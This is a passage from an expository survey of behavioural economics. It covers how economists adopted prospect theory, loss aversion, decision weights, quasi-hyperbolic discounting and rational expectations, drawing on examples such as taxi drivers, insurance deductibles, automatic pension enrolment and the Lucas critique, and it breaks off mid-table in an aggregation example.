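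Paul Heidhues and Kőszegi applied the model to shop prices. A shop that sometimes sells a product at a very low price makes customers expect they may go home with it. Leaving without it then feels like a loss, so they buy even when the price is above what the product is worth to them. This could explain why supermarket prices jump between a regular price and various sale prices.

The best-known application is to New York taxi drivers, who can choose how long they work. In 1997 Colin Camerer and three colleagues found that drivers worked fewer hours on days when their hourly earnings were higher. They suggested that each driver had a daily income target and disliked falling short of it. Critics found it odd that people would work less when work paid better. Kőszegi and Rabin replied that drivers may well work longer on days they expect to be good, and stop early only when the morning turns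 out better than expected. In 2011 Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng estimated each driver's expected income and hours from the driver's record, and found that drivers tended to stop when they had reached both. But in 2015 Henry Farber, using data on all the city's taxi trips, reported that most drivers worked longer when earnings rose, whether or not they had expected the rise.

Economists had a similar argument about trade in small goods. Jack Knetsch gave half of his subjects a mug and the other half a chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. Of those with a mug, 89% kept it, and only 10% of those with chocolate swapped it for a mug. The usual explanation is that people count what they give away as a loss. John List repeated the test at a sports-card market and found that ordinary visitors behaved like Knetsch's subjects, but dealers swapped readily. He concluded that prospect theory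 may not describe experienced traders well. Kőszegi and Rabin answered that dealers expect to part with whatever they acquire, so a swap does not feel like a loss to them.

That answer may be right, but it can make the theory fit any result unless someone measures or controls the expectations. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster did so in 2011 by varying the chance that subjects would be allowed to swap, and found that people who expected to keep their mug were keener to keep it. Ori Heffetz and List later separated expectations from the assignment of an object, and found that expectations had little effect. Barberis thought in 2012 that the Kőszegi–Rabin proposal was thoughtful but unlikely to be completely correct, especially in finance, where investors have other natural points of comparison.

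### Loss aversion without the rest

Loss aversion was easier to adopt, because an economist can add it to a standard model with one extra number. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler used it in 1995 to explain the equity premium puzzle: American shares have historically outperformed government bills by far more than standard models can justify. Because shares lose money in many years, an investor who checks her portfolio once a year and feels losses about twice as strongly as gains will hold them only if they pay much more than bills on average.

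*Prospect Theory and Asset Prices* (Barberis, Huang and Santos, 2001) built this idea into a full model of the stock market. The investor in the model gets utility from consumption, as in the traditional model, but also from gains and losses on shares. If her shares fall from $100 to $80 and losses count double, the pain is 40. If she had gained $10 beforehand, the first $10 of the loss counts only once, and the pain is 30. She therefore becomes more willing to take risks when prices rise, which pushes them up further, and more cautious when they fall. The model produced both high average returns and large swings in prices. It needed the effect of earlier gains to produce a large premium, because loss aversion alone could not.

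The same model shows how selectively economists could use the theory. Barberis and colleagues replaced the curved value function with two straight lines and used ordinary probabilities instead of decision weights, in both cases "for simplicity". They left out the appeal of breaking even after a loss because they could not find a tractable way to include it. They also stressed that their investor, apart from her unusual preferences, was rational and consistent over time.

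David Genesove and Christopher Mayer found that, among flats for sale in Boston in the 1990s with the same expected selling price, owners who stood to sell for less than they had paid set higher asking prices. Wei-Yin Hu and Jason Scott suggested that retired people avoid annuities, which pay an income for life, because dying early would mean a large loss on the purchase.

Evidence from high stakes has partly answered the objection that loss aversion appears only in the laboratory. Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer found that professional golfers try harder on putts for par, the standard score for a hole, than on other putts, as if missing par counted as a loss. Some laboratory evidence is less secure. Charles Plott, who had helped to confirm preference reversals, showed with Kathryn Zeiler that changes in procedure can greatly alter how reluctant people are to swap mugs. Some subjects may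 have thought that the object they were handed was the better one, or that exchanging a gift would be rude.

### Diminishing sensitivity and decision weights

Economists have made little use of diminishing sensitivity. Its main application is the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep those that have fallen. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman argued in 1985 that an investor who is losing becomes willing to gamble on breaking even because further losses hurt progressively less. When theorists tried to derive the effect formally, some found that the value function would have to curve much more than experiments suggest. With an exponent of 0.88, doubling a loss still makes it 1.84 times as bad. Barberis and Wei Xiong proposed instead that people enjoy selling at a profit and dislike selling at a loss, which keeps the reference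 point but does not require the value function to curve.

Decision weights took longer to catch on than loss aversion, but Barberis judged by 2012 that they had much stronger support in finance, insurance and gambling. Justin Sydnor studied 50,000 customers of an American home insurer. Those who chose a $500 deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays, paid an average premium of $715 a year, when a $1,000 deductible would have cost them $615. They therefore paid an extra $100 to avoid a 5% chance of losing another $500, an average loss of $25.

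The 1992 functions give a 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 0.11, so avoiding the extra $500 is worth about $56 if curvature is ignored. This explains some of the overpayment, but not all of it. If the customer expects to pay the premium, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, only the deductible feels like a loss. Multiplying $56 by the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 then gives about $125, more than enough to justify the $100. Sydnor favoured an explanation based on probability weighting. Levon Barseghyan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from home and car insurance, but insurance data alone cannot distinguish people who give small risks extra weight from people who overestimate those risks.

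In finance, Barberis and Ming Huang used decision weights to predict that investors would overpay for shares with a small chance of an enormous gain. Such shares should then earn low returns on average, and several later studies found that they do. Shares of newly listed companies are one example, since most do poorly while a few gain enormously. Clifton Green and Byoung-Hyoun Hwang found that the more a new share resembled a lottery ticket, the worse its long-run return. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers gave a similar explanation for why people bet too much on long shots in horse races.

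Weighting probabilities this way can affect prices even if only some investors do it. Investors who follow expected utility theory could in principle sell the overpriced shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. But this is costly and risky, so they may leave much of the overpricing in place. Economists who thought that markets would cancel out individual anomalies found this evidence harder to dismiss than a laboratory experiment.

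### Framing as a separate assumption

Economists mostly did not adopt the editing phase, and Tversky and Kahneman conceded in 1992 that nobody had a formal theory of framing. In their "Asian disease" problem, people chose differently between the same health policies depending on whether the policies were described by lives saved or by deaths. A model whose agent maximises a function of final outcomes cannot easily represent this, because the outcomes are the same under both descriptions.

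One form of framing did return to economics. Barberis, Huang and Thaler showed in 2006 that loss aversion alone does not explain why people refuse the bet to lose $100 or win $110. Everyone already faces other risks, to their wages or their savings, and a loss-averse person who considered the bet together with those risks would usually accept it, since the results would partly offset each other. People who refuse must be judging the bet on its own, which economists call narrow framing. Benartzi and Thaler's investor likewise looks only at her shares. But economists assume narrow framing where they need it, and Barberis says that researchers do not yet fully understand when or why it occurs. The 1979 theory at least listed some of the operations by which people simplify a choice.

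Framing has been more useful for changing behaviour than for modelling it. In several experiments, teachers, students and factory workers tried harder when they stood to lose a bonus than when they stood to earn one. Thaler and Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow plan raises employees' pension contributions only when their pay goes up, so their take-home pay never falls.

Even so, prospect theory had only a modest place in economics in 2012. Economists had hardly used it in health economics, public finance or macroeconomics, and Gregory Mankiw's 900-page introductory textbook did not mention it. Barberis did not object to teaching traditional utility first, because it is simpler. Finance has gone further, and *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume* (Barberis 2018) presents utility from gains and losses as one of three main frameworks in behavioural finance.

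### One deviation at a time

Kahneman was dissatisfied with how economists had used his work. Starmer and Sugden recount his complaint that behavioural economists always start with a rational agent and add one exception, so that the agent is "fully rational, except for" whatever explains the anomaly. He thought such models could never move far from the rational-choice model. He also thought they did not accumulate, because an economist who explains a new anomaly often drops the earlier deviations. He accepted that economists need tractable models, but he wanted a theory of the whole human being.

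Starmer and Sugden defend the method, which they had used themselves when they developed and tested regret theory with Graham Loomes. They distinguish between two uses of a model. An economist may want the best available model for a particular job, and then a small change to the standard one is often worth making. Or she may want to learn whether one mechanism affects behaviour, and then she has to hold everything else constant. She need not believe that people are rational in every other way, any more than a chemist who varies one ingredient believes that the others do not matter.

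They add that Kahneman's own experiments worked like this. The disease problem changes only the wording, which should not matter according to a principle of rationality. One-deviation research can also turn up mechanisms that nobody was looking for. While testing regret theory, Starmer and Sugden found that people give an event more weight when a description splits it into several smaller events. This is the kind of fact about intuitive judgement that interested Kahneman, and it produced the circular choices that pleased him in 1999.

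This is a good defence of the method as a way to make discoveries, but it is less convincing as an answer about applied work. Knowing that loss aversion, decision weights and narrow framing each affect choices does not tell an economist how they work together. The stock-market model of 2001 left out decision weights, while the model of lottery-like shares relied on them. Researchers later combined the two to explain the equity premium, since people who overweight the chance of a crash will demand a still higher return. The work has therefore accumulated to some degree, but in 2018 Barberis could still report that behavioural finance had no single, widely used model of both beliefs and preferences.

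### Recent tests

The choices that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 are easy to reproduce. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currencies. The results matched for 94% of the questions, although many effects were smaller than before. The choices were hypothetical, as in 1979, but the main patterns persist with real money. In an earlier experiment, Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata paid students in Beijing about three times their monthly income for a single session, and the students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its average payoff.

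Even when experiments reproduce the choices, prospect theory may not explain them correctly, and researchers disagree most about loss aversion. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that much of the evidence, including the mug experiments, may show only that people tend to leave things as they are. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart had already made loss aversion disappear, and even reverse, by changing the range of gains and losses that subjects saw. But Alexander Brown and colleagues collected 607 published estimates and found that on average people gave losses nearly twice the weight of gains. That average may partly reflect the subjects researchers usually recruit. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that about half were not loss averse, and that many accepted bets that lose money on average.

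Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested the rank-based weights of the 1992 version directly and published the results in 2020. They showed subjects lotteries with three possible prizes, raised one prize slightly, and asked how large a cut in another prize they would accept before preferring the original lottery. They then repeated the question with a different third prize, so that the raised prize moved from second-largest to largest. If weights depend on rank, the acceptable cut should change sharply when the rank changes. It hardly changed, although the usual estimates of the theory implied a change about ten times as large as any in the data.

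Subjects who ignored the third prize because it was the same in both lotteries would also have given these answers. But ignoring what two options share is one of the editing operations that Tversky and Kahneman left out of the formal theory in 1992, so this explanation is not enough by itself to defend the formula. The results also counted against the 1979 weights, which imply that splitting one prize into two slightly different ones makes a gamble more attractive. Bernheim and Sprenger did not find this effect, although Starmer and Sugden had earlier found evidence of such an effect. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people dislike gambles with many different outcomes because such gambles are complicated.

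In 2024, Ryan Oprea tested whether complexity could produce the patterns of prospect theory even without risk. His subjects valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. A lottery paid the contents of one box drawn at random, while a riskless version, which Oprea called a mirror, paid the average of all the boxes. If 10 boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror pays $2.50. Yet subjects overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, much as they did with lotteries. They also showed something like loss aversion when they could not lose anything, and those who made the largest errors with mirrors tended to have the strongest anomalies with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what an option is worth.

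Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied that many subjects had not understood the task, since most had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who had answered them all correctly valued the mirrors at close to their true worth, but still valued the lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. Confusion alone can also produce the same pattern as decision weights. Someone who picks a random value between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, which is too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and too little for one worth $22.50.

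The reply weakens Oprea's claim that lotteries and mirrors produce the same behaviour for the same reason. It does not settle how much of the pattern in lotteries comes from mistakes, because dropping everyone who failed a question also removes the people most likely to find lotteries hard. The answer would matter to Sydnor's insurance customers, who pay $100 to avoid an average cost of $25. If they do so because they truly dislike the risk, an adviser has no obvious reason to change their minds, but if the comparison is just hard to work out, showing them the calculation might save them money.

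## Present bias: an anomaly absorbed with one extra parameter

Economists took up prospect theory slowly and in pieces. They adopted present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, much faster. Psychologists had evidence of it by the 1970s, but few economists paid attention until 1997, when David Laibson expressed it in a convenient formula. Within a few years, others were using the formula to study saving, addiction, job search and retirement.

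### A constant rate of discount

In the standard model of choice over time, exponential discounting, a person values a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on at

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

Here u is the utility of consumption in a single period, and the discount factor δ is usually a little below 1. If δ is 0.9 a year, a pleasure counts for 90% of its full value when it is one year away and 81% when two years away.

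Earlier economists had explained impatience by a mixture of motives. In 1834 John Rae listed people's concern for others, their self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure within reach. Paul Samuelson reduced these motives to one number in a five-page article of 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility, and that choices over time were only a step in his method. He assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". He also warned of "serious limitations" and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities.

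Samuelson disavowed any link between this sum and welfare, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. Economists still adopted his model almost at once, both to describe behaviour and to judge public policies. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to the model's simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since no research had shown that it was accurate.

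A constant discount rate also keeps a person's plans consistent. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that someone who reconsiders her spending plan when nothing unexpected has happened is certain to keep to it only if she discounts at a constant rate. Suppose that in 1956 she divides her money between 1957 and 1958. With exponential discounting, 1958 counts for δ times as much as 1957, and this is still true when 1957 arrives. If her discount rate depends on how far away a date is, the relative weight of the two years changes as they approach, and so does the best way to divide the money.

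Strotz expected a person who did not notice this problem to become a spendthrift. Someone who did notice could bind herself in advance, or choose the best plan that she would follow. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used, and he saw nothing irrational in such precautions.

### From pigeons to β and δ

Psychologists meanwhile found that animals do not discount at a constant rate. Ainslie (2015), in *The Cardinal Anomalies that Led to Behavioral Economics*, describes experiments in which pigeons pecked at keys for grain. The value of a reward to them was roughly inversely proportional to its delay, so it followed a hyperbola, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. An animal that discounts this way prefers the larger, later of two rewards while both are distant, but switches to the smaller, earlier one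 when it is close.

People do much the same with money over months or years. *"Economics and Psychology"?* (Rubinstein, 2003) quotes a study by Ainslie and Haslam in which most subjects said they would take a $100 cheque now over a $200 cheque in two years, but the same people did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight.

In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, replaced the curve with a single step:

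U = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …]

The extra parameter β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of all future payoffs. Laibson called this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. He took the formula from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who had used it to model altruism between generations.

Suppose that β is 0.7, δ is 1, each period is a day, and utility simply equals money:

| Choice | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 |
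|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 0.7 × 110 = 77 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 110 = 77 |

The person takes the $100 in the first choice and the $110 in the second. But after 30 days the second choice will have become the same as the first, so if she can reconsider, she will switch to the $100. Under exponential discounting, delaying both payments by the same amount multiplies their values by the same factor, so her ranking of them cannot change.

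The step is a cruder description than the hyperbola. In this example, she changes her mind only on the day the $100 becomes available, because one day earlier the values are 70 and 77. Ainslie sees the formula as a compromise by economists who were uncomfortable with preferences that keep shifting over time.

The consumers in Laibson's model foresee such changes of mind and protect themselves by holding assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as houses and pensions. By his count, more than two thirds of American households' domestic assets in 1994 were of this kind, though he accepted that people also have other reasons to hold them. The model could explain why people's spending follows their income so closely. It also suggested that easier borrowing had reduced saving in the United States by making these assets less effective as a restraint.

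### Why the formula spread

If β equals 1, Laibson's formula becomes the old one, so an economist could keep an existing model of saving, add one number, and use data to test whether it was below 1. Economists treat a person with conflicting preferences as a series of "selves", one for each period, who play a game against each other, and they already had methods for solving such games. Laibson still had to restrict how wages could vary over time before the usual methods would work.

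Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, formalized this practice as a method for building what he called portable extensions of existing models. The economist writes the new psychological assumption as a parameter, so that one value gives the old theory and other values give the new one. She also defines the new model in every situation where the old one makes a prediction, so that others can apply it beyond the original problem. Laibson's formula meets both conditions. It also produces the kind of agent Kahneman complained about, who is fully rational with one exception.

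Rubinstein was puzzled that economists had welcomed this model after being much more hostile to alternatives to expected utility theory, even though those alternatives had at least as much evidence behind them and firmer axioms. One alternative, rank-dependent utility, also contains the old theory as a special case, since it becomes expected utility when the decision weights equal the probabilities, so that feature cannot fully explain the different reception. But rank-dependent utility needs a whole weighting function, and the weight on each prize depends on the other prizes in the gamble. The present-bias model adds only one number, β, and economists can still add up utilities date by date.

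Laibson published *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* in 1997, but Phelps and Pollak had published the formula in 1968 and Ainslie had described the hyperbolic curve in 1975, so the formula's convenience does not explain why economists took it up when they did. Laibson's explanation for the neglect was that most economists avoided studying preferences that conflict over time. He showed that such preferences could help answer questions economists were already asking, such as why Americans were saving less. It probably also helped that he was an economist and presented a psychological finding as a game between maximisers. The paper now has more than 3,000 citations in the EconPapers index.

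### Automatic enrolment in pensions

The model applies naturally to retirement saving, because the effort comes now and the benefit much later. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a pension account into which workers pay part of their wages and employers often pay too. Suppose that filling in the form costs a worker 10 units of effort and the pension is worth 12 units to her later. With β at 0.7 and δ at 1, enrolling today is worth 0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6 to her, while enrolling tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4, so she decides to wait until tomorrow. She may put it off indefinitely unless she realises she will feel the same way then.

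Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically unless they opted out. Participation rose significantly, although the plan's financial terms stayed the same. Many of the new members also kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. The default was a low-risk money market fund. Other employees put less than 10% of their contributions there and more than 70% into shares, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

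These results are hard to reconcile with a fully rational worker who can change her contributions at no cost, but they are not specific evidence for β. Madrian and Shea attributed them to inertia and to employees' belief that the default was advice. Choukhmane later accounted for similar behaviour with a $250 cost of changing contributions, frequent job changes, and employer payments that workers keep in full only after some years.

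The long-run effect on savings was also smaller than early research suggested. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly contribution increases, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with 56,000 hired in the year before. They subtracted money that employees withdrew or forfeited when they left, and assumed people would behave the same way in their next jobs.

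Automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income at the four firms that introduced it alone. The average increase across all nine firms was also 0.6%, but the methods of the earliest studies would have put it at 2.6%. For someone who earns $50,000, those estimates amount to $300 and $1,300 a year.

Part of the gap closes because workers hired before automatic enrolment catch up. Their participation rose from about 25% after one month to about 80% after 20 months in a comparison charted in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. Many employees also left before they had earned the right to all of their employer's contributions, and those who left took out 42% of their balances in cash. Beshears, Choi and Laibson (2018) had already found, in *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment*, that automatic enrolment had raised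 balances by only 4–5% of first-year pay eight years after hiring.

Nine firms are a small sample, as Choi and colleagues say, and a more representative one could give a different figure. The disappointing result is consistent with present bias. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which the impatience that makes automatic enrolment effective at first also leads people to spend the savings once they change jobs. But because present bias can explain both the early success and its later erosion, it needs support from other evidence.

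### Rubinstein's similarity test

Rubinstein argued that the experiments behind hyperbolic discounting fit equally well with an account in which people compare the two amounts and the two dates separately. If only the dates seem similar, people choose the larger amount, and if only the amounts seem similar, they choose the earlier date. Otherwise, they use some other criterion. Thirty days and 31 days seem similar, so people decide by the amount, but today and tomorrow don't seem similar.

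To separate the two accounts, he asked one group of students to choose between $467.00 in June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55% preferred to wait. He asked another group to choose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and 54% preferred not to wait. Under hyperbolic discounting, with the usual assumptions about utility, someone who refuses 39 cents for a one-day delay in 2005 should also refuse it for any earlier day. Over 365 days, 39 cents a day comes to $142.35, more than the $140.07 offered for waiting the whole year, so she should refuse that too. The similarity account fits both results, because $467.00 and $467.39 look almost the same.

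Both majorities were narrow, and each student answered only one of the questions. If the groups were alike, the figures imply only that at least 9% of students would have given the inconsistent pair of answers. A second experiment is more convincing because many students answered both questions. When Rubinstein offered $1,000 on 1 December or $997 a month earlier, 54% took the earlier payment. When he offered four payments of $1,000 over the year or four of $997, each a month earlier, only 34% chose the earlier schedule. Under hyperbolic discounting, anyone who gives up $3 to get the December payment a month earlier should do the same for payments that arrive sooner. But of the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 took the earlier December payment and rejected the earlier schedule.

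These results also count against exponential discounting, and Rubinstein regarded β as only a minor modification of it. He wanted economists to study how people reach decisions. But his procedure does not specify which amounts count as similar, or what people do when neither comparison settles the choice. Stevens (2016) dealt with the first problem by asking participants which amounts and delays seemed similar. The procedure would still be hard to use for forecasting national saving, and Rubinstein conceded that it might conflict with transitivity.

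Other economists questioned whether the experiments revealed anything unusual about discounting. Noor (2009) calculated that people who do not discount the future at all could seem extremely impatient if they expected to be slightly better off soon, because money is worth more to them while they have less of it. *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?* quotes a 2011 paper by Steffen Andersen and three colleagues, who tested a representative sample of 413 Danish adults and found no evidence of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Economists accepted β while the evidence for it was open to dispute, much as they had accepted δ.

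### Which preference counts

Present bias makes it harder for economists to give advice. In the example with β at 0.7, a woman prefers $110 when the payments are a month away but $100 when she can have it at once, so her choices do not show which she really wants. Economists who used the model often set β to 1 and judged her welfare by δ alone, though "with some hesitation", as Rubinstein observed. This treats the extra pull of the present as an error and relies on the preferences she had when planning ahead.

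Some behavior supports this practice. On every earlier day she prefers the $110, and some people pay to hold themselves to their plans. But Frederick and colleagues point out that people often do not see departures from exponential discounting as mistakes, even on reflection. The practice also treats Samuelson's formula as a measure of welfare, which he had said it was not. The choice matters for policy. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which, if present bias varies enough between people, the best savings system locks away a large part of their wealth until retirement.

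Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the general method of removing supposed errors from people's choices to find their true preferences. They argue that it assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts her decisions. Psychologists have found many mechanisms that affect choice, but none that would give this inner agent complete and consistent preferences. There is also no reason to assume that slow, reflective thinking, which some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking, could make consistent choices alone. It evolved later and may mainly support the automatic kind.

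Infante and colleagues take their main example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote about a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever is displayed most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein wanted the manager to help customers choose as they would with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, and a "SuperReasoner" who has all these powers but shares Joe's feelings. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. If these facts do not determine which is better, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without making a mistake. Self-control would help him carry out a judgement, but it would not help him decide which judgement to make.

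Infante and colleagues suspect that economists fell into this way of thinking because of how they build models. When a behavioural model contains the standard one as a special case, it is tempting to treat the standard values as rational and any difference from them as a mistake. The feature that made β easy to adopt therefore also made it easy to call an error. But the standard model may be a good first approximation to what people choose without describing how they reason, let alone how they would reason without mistakes. (AI researchers face a similar problem when they try to infer a person's true preferences from biased choices.)

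Behavioural welfare economists can reply that they do not need an inner agent. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying only on choices that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change. If delay counts as such a circumstance, their rule does not rank $100 against $110 for the woman in the example, because her choice depends on when she makes it. It ranks $150 above $100, because with β at 0.7 she values $150 tomorrow at $105 today, so she would wait for it even if she could have the $100 at once. Bernheim and Rangel would also disregard choices people make when their attention or judgement is impaired. Their approach avoids inventing preferences, but it either leaves many questions open or requires someone to decide which choices to disregard.

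Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker gave a more practical defence. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Bleichrodt and his colleagues proposed correcting those answers to fit expected utility theory. They admitted that true underlying preferences might not exist, but thought correction was the best anyone could do when a decision had to be made. Infante and colleagues accept such corrections if the doctor is only making the data usable and does not claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. On the same terms, an economist designing a pension could set β to 1, but she would have to defend that as her own judgement about what is good for savers.

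## Rational expectations: why macroeconomics was hard to rebuild

Adding β to a model of saving changes how much weight a person gives to the future. Macroeconomics, which studies inflation, unemployment and growth across a whole economy, also has to describe what people expect to happen. A firm's investment depends on the prices and taxes it expects, and those prices depend partly on what other firms expect. Since the 1970s macroeconomists have mostly assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts match the model's own predictions. This assumption requires far more of people than expected utility theory does, yet it spread in the same decade that Kahneman and Tversky published their catalogue of violations of that theory.

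### Muth's hypothesis

When John Muth proposed rational expectations in 1961, economists usually assumed that farmers and firms forecast prices by extrapolating from past ones. Suppose farmers plant a crop that cannot be stored and sell it a season later. If they expect a price of e pounds a sack, they grow 6e thousand sacks. Buyers take 100 − 4p thousand sacks at a price of p pounds. If farmers expect £10, they grow 60,000 sacks, which sell for £10 each.

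Now suppose bad weather pushes the price up to £12 and farmers expect it to stay there. They grow 72,000 sacks and the price falls to £7. Expecting £7, they grow only 42,000, and the price jumps to £14.50. The year after, it falls to £3.25. The farmers are wrong every year in a way anyone could notice, because a high forecast always leads to a low price.

In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) argued that an economist whose forecasts were much better than the firms' could profit by speculating, running a firm or selling the forecasts. He proposed that expectations on average match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. In the example, the forecast price e must satisfy 6e = 100 − 4e, so it is £10. Weather still moves the actual price, and individual farmers may disagree, but their average forecast is not predictably too high or too low.

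Muth did not believe that businessmen solve equations, so rational expectations was another as-if theory. He thought existing models "do not assume enough rationality", while Herbert Simon, also at Carnegie, was arguing the opposite.

Muth had some evidence for his hypothesis. One study had found that farmers' average forecasts were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation. If farmers projected the last price forward, prices would peak every two production periods, but for several commodities the peaks were more than three periods apart. Surveys showed that firms underestimated how much things would change, but Muth pointed out that good forecasters do this too. Nobody can foresee the weather, so sensible forecasts vary less than prices do.

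### Lucas's critique of policy forecasts

Muth's paper had little influence for about a decade. Meanwhile, governments relied on large statistical models, often with more than a hundred equations, which described how consumption, investment and wages had responded to past events. To compare two policies, an economist put each one into the same equations. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this procedure was unsound because a change of policy also changes how people respond.

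One of his examples was a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machinery. Take a machine that costs £100 and loses 15% of its value each year through wear, and let the interest rate be 14%. With a credit of 10%, and leaving out the tax on profits, a firm's cost of using the machine for a year is:

| | No credit | Permanent credit | Credit this year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | £100 | £90 | £90 |
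| Interest | £14 | £12.60 | £12.60 |
| Value of the machine after a year | £85 | £76.50 | £85 |
| Cost of a year's use | £29 | £26.10 | £17.60 |

A permanent credit saves the firm only £2.90, because it also lowers what the used machine will be worth. A credit that ends after a year saves £11.40, so firms hurry to buy before it ends. An economist who had assumed that tax changes were permanent when estimating their effect would expect a much smaller response. Lucas calculated that the true effect would be about 4.5 times the forecast if firms knew that the credit returned about every five years and lasted one year. This ratio is larger than in the table because firms also hold off buying while they wait for the next credit.

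He made a similar argument about inflation and output. Suppliers who see their own price rise cannot tell at first whether their product has become more valuable or all prices are going up, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. Past data will then show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if a government tries to use this trade-off by keeping inflation permanently higher, suppliers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

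Lucas thought the old models forecast well over the next few quarters, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them, and he accepted that people usually adapt slowly. Keynesian economists replied that shifts in expectations were not the main reason inflation and unemployment had both risen in the 1970s. The critique matters more for some policies than for others, and the tax credit is a favourable case for Lucas because its whole purpose is to change the timing of purchases.

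The critique nevertheless changed what economists required of a model. If firms change their investment rule whenever policy changes, economists need to base the model on something that policy doesn't change. Macroeconomists chose people's preferences and firms' technology as these microfoundations, and used them to work out the best decisions under each policy. They became suspicious of models in which households follow a rule of thumb, even those that fitted the data well, unless the modeler could explain how the rule would change under a new policy.

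Lucas assumed, rather than proved, that the equations describe optimal decisions, and he showed that such decisions change with policy. People who learn slowly from their mistakes would also change their behaviour. The critique therefore rules out treating habits as fixed, but it allows any theory that explains how habits change, and rational choice was the one economists already had.

### Beliefs without free parameters

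An economist whose model includes expectations has to specify what they are. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, quotes Thomas Sargent's explanation that the rational expectations hypothesis won because it removed people's expectations as free variables while "adding no free parameters". In the farmers example, the forecast of £10 comes entirely from the supply and demand curves. Under the older assumption of adaptive expectations, farmers correct some fraction of their last error, and the economist has to choose that fraction.

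Rational expectations made complete models easier to build. In 1980, Lucas described his task as writing a computer program that would take a policy rule as input and produce statistics about the economy as output. With rational expectations, the program needs no separate data on what people believe.

An economist who gives up rational expectations must choose another assumption about how people form expectations. Sargent observed that there are infinitely many ways to be wrong but "only one way to be correct". Farmers might expect last year's price, a five-year average, or whatever their neighbours expect. Each assumption produces a different history of prices, and a modeller who can pick freely among them can explain almost anything. Macroeconomists call this the "wilderness" of non-rational expectations.

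The worry is a legitimate reason to limit what economists can assume about expectations, but surveys of what people actually expect could provide some of those limits. Assuming rationality also doesn't always lead to a single forecast. Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper could correctly expect either to buy the coat or to leave without it. Macroeconomic models can also have several self-fulfilling outcomes, and the economist must choose between them on other grounds.

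### From rational individuals to a representative agent

Macroeconomists wanted to derive the behaviour of the whole economy from individual choices just as theorists were discovering how little such choices imply about it. In a series of results between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that some population of perfectly rational consumers could produce almost any continuous relationship between prices and the total amount of each good people want to buy or sell. This holds as long as total spending matches total income and it makes no difference whether prices are in pounds or pence. An economy of perfectly rational consumers may therefore have many sets of prices at which markets clear, and its prices need not settle at any of them.

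Two shoppers can each choose consistently while their combined purchases are inconsistent. Suppose Ann and Bob have £12 each. Ann always buys six packets of coffee first and spends whatever is left on tea. Bob buys six packets of tea first and spends the rest on coffee.

| Prices | Ann buys | Bob buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea £1, coffee £2 | 6 coffee | 6 tea, 3 coffee | 6 tea, 9 coffee |
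| Tea £2, coffee £1 | 3 tea, 6 coffee | 6 tea | 9 tea, 6 coffee |

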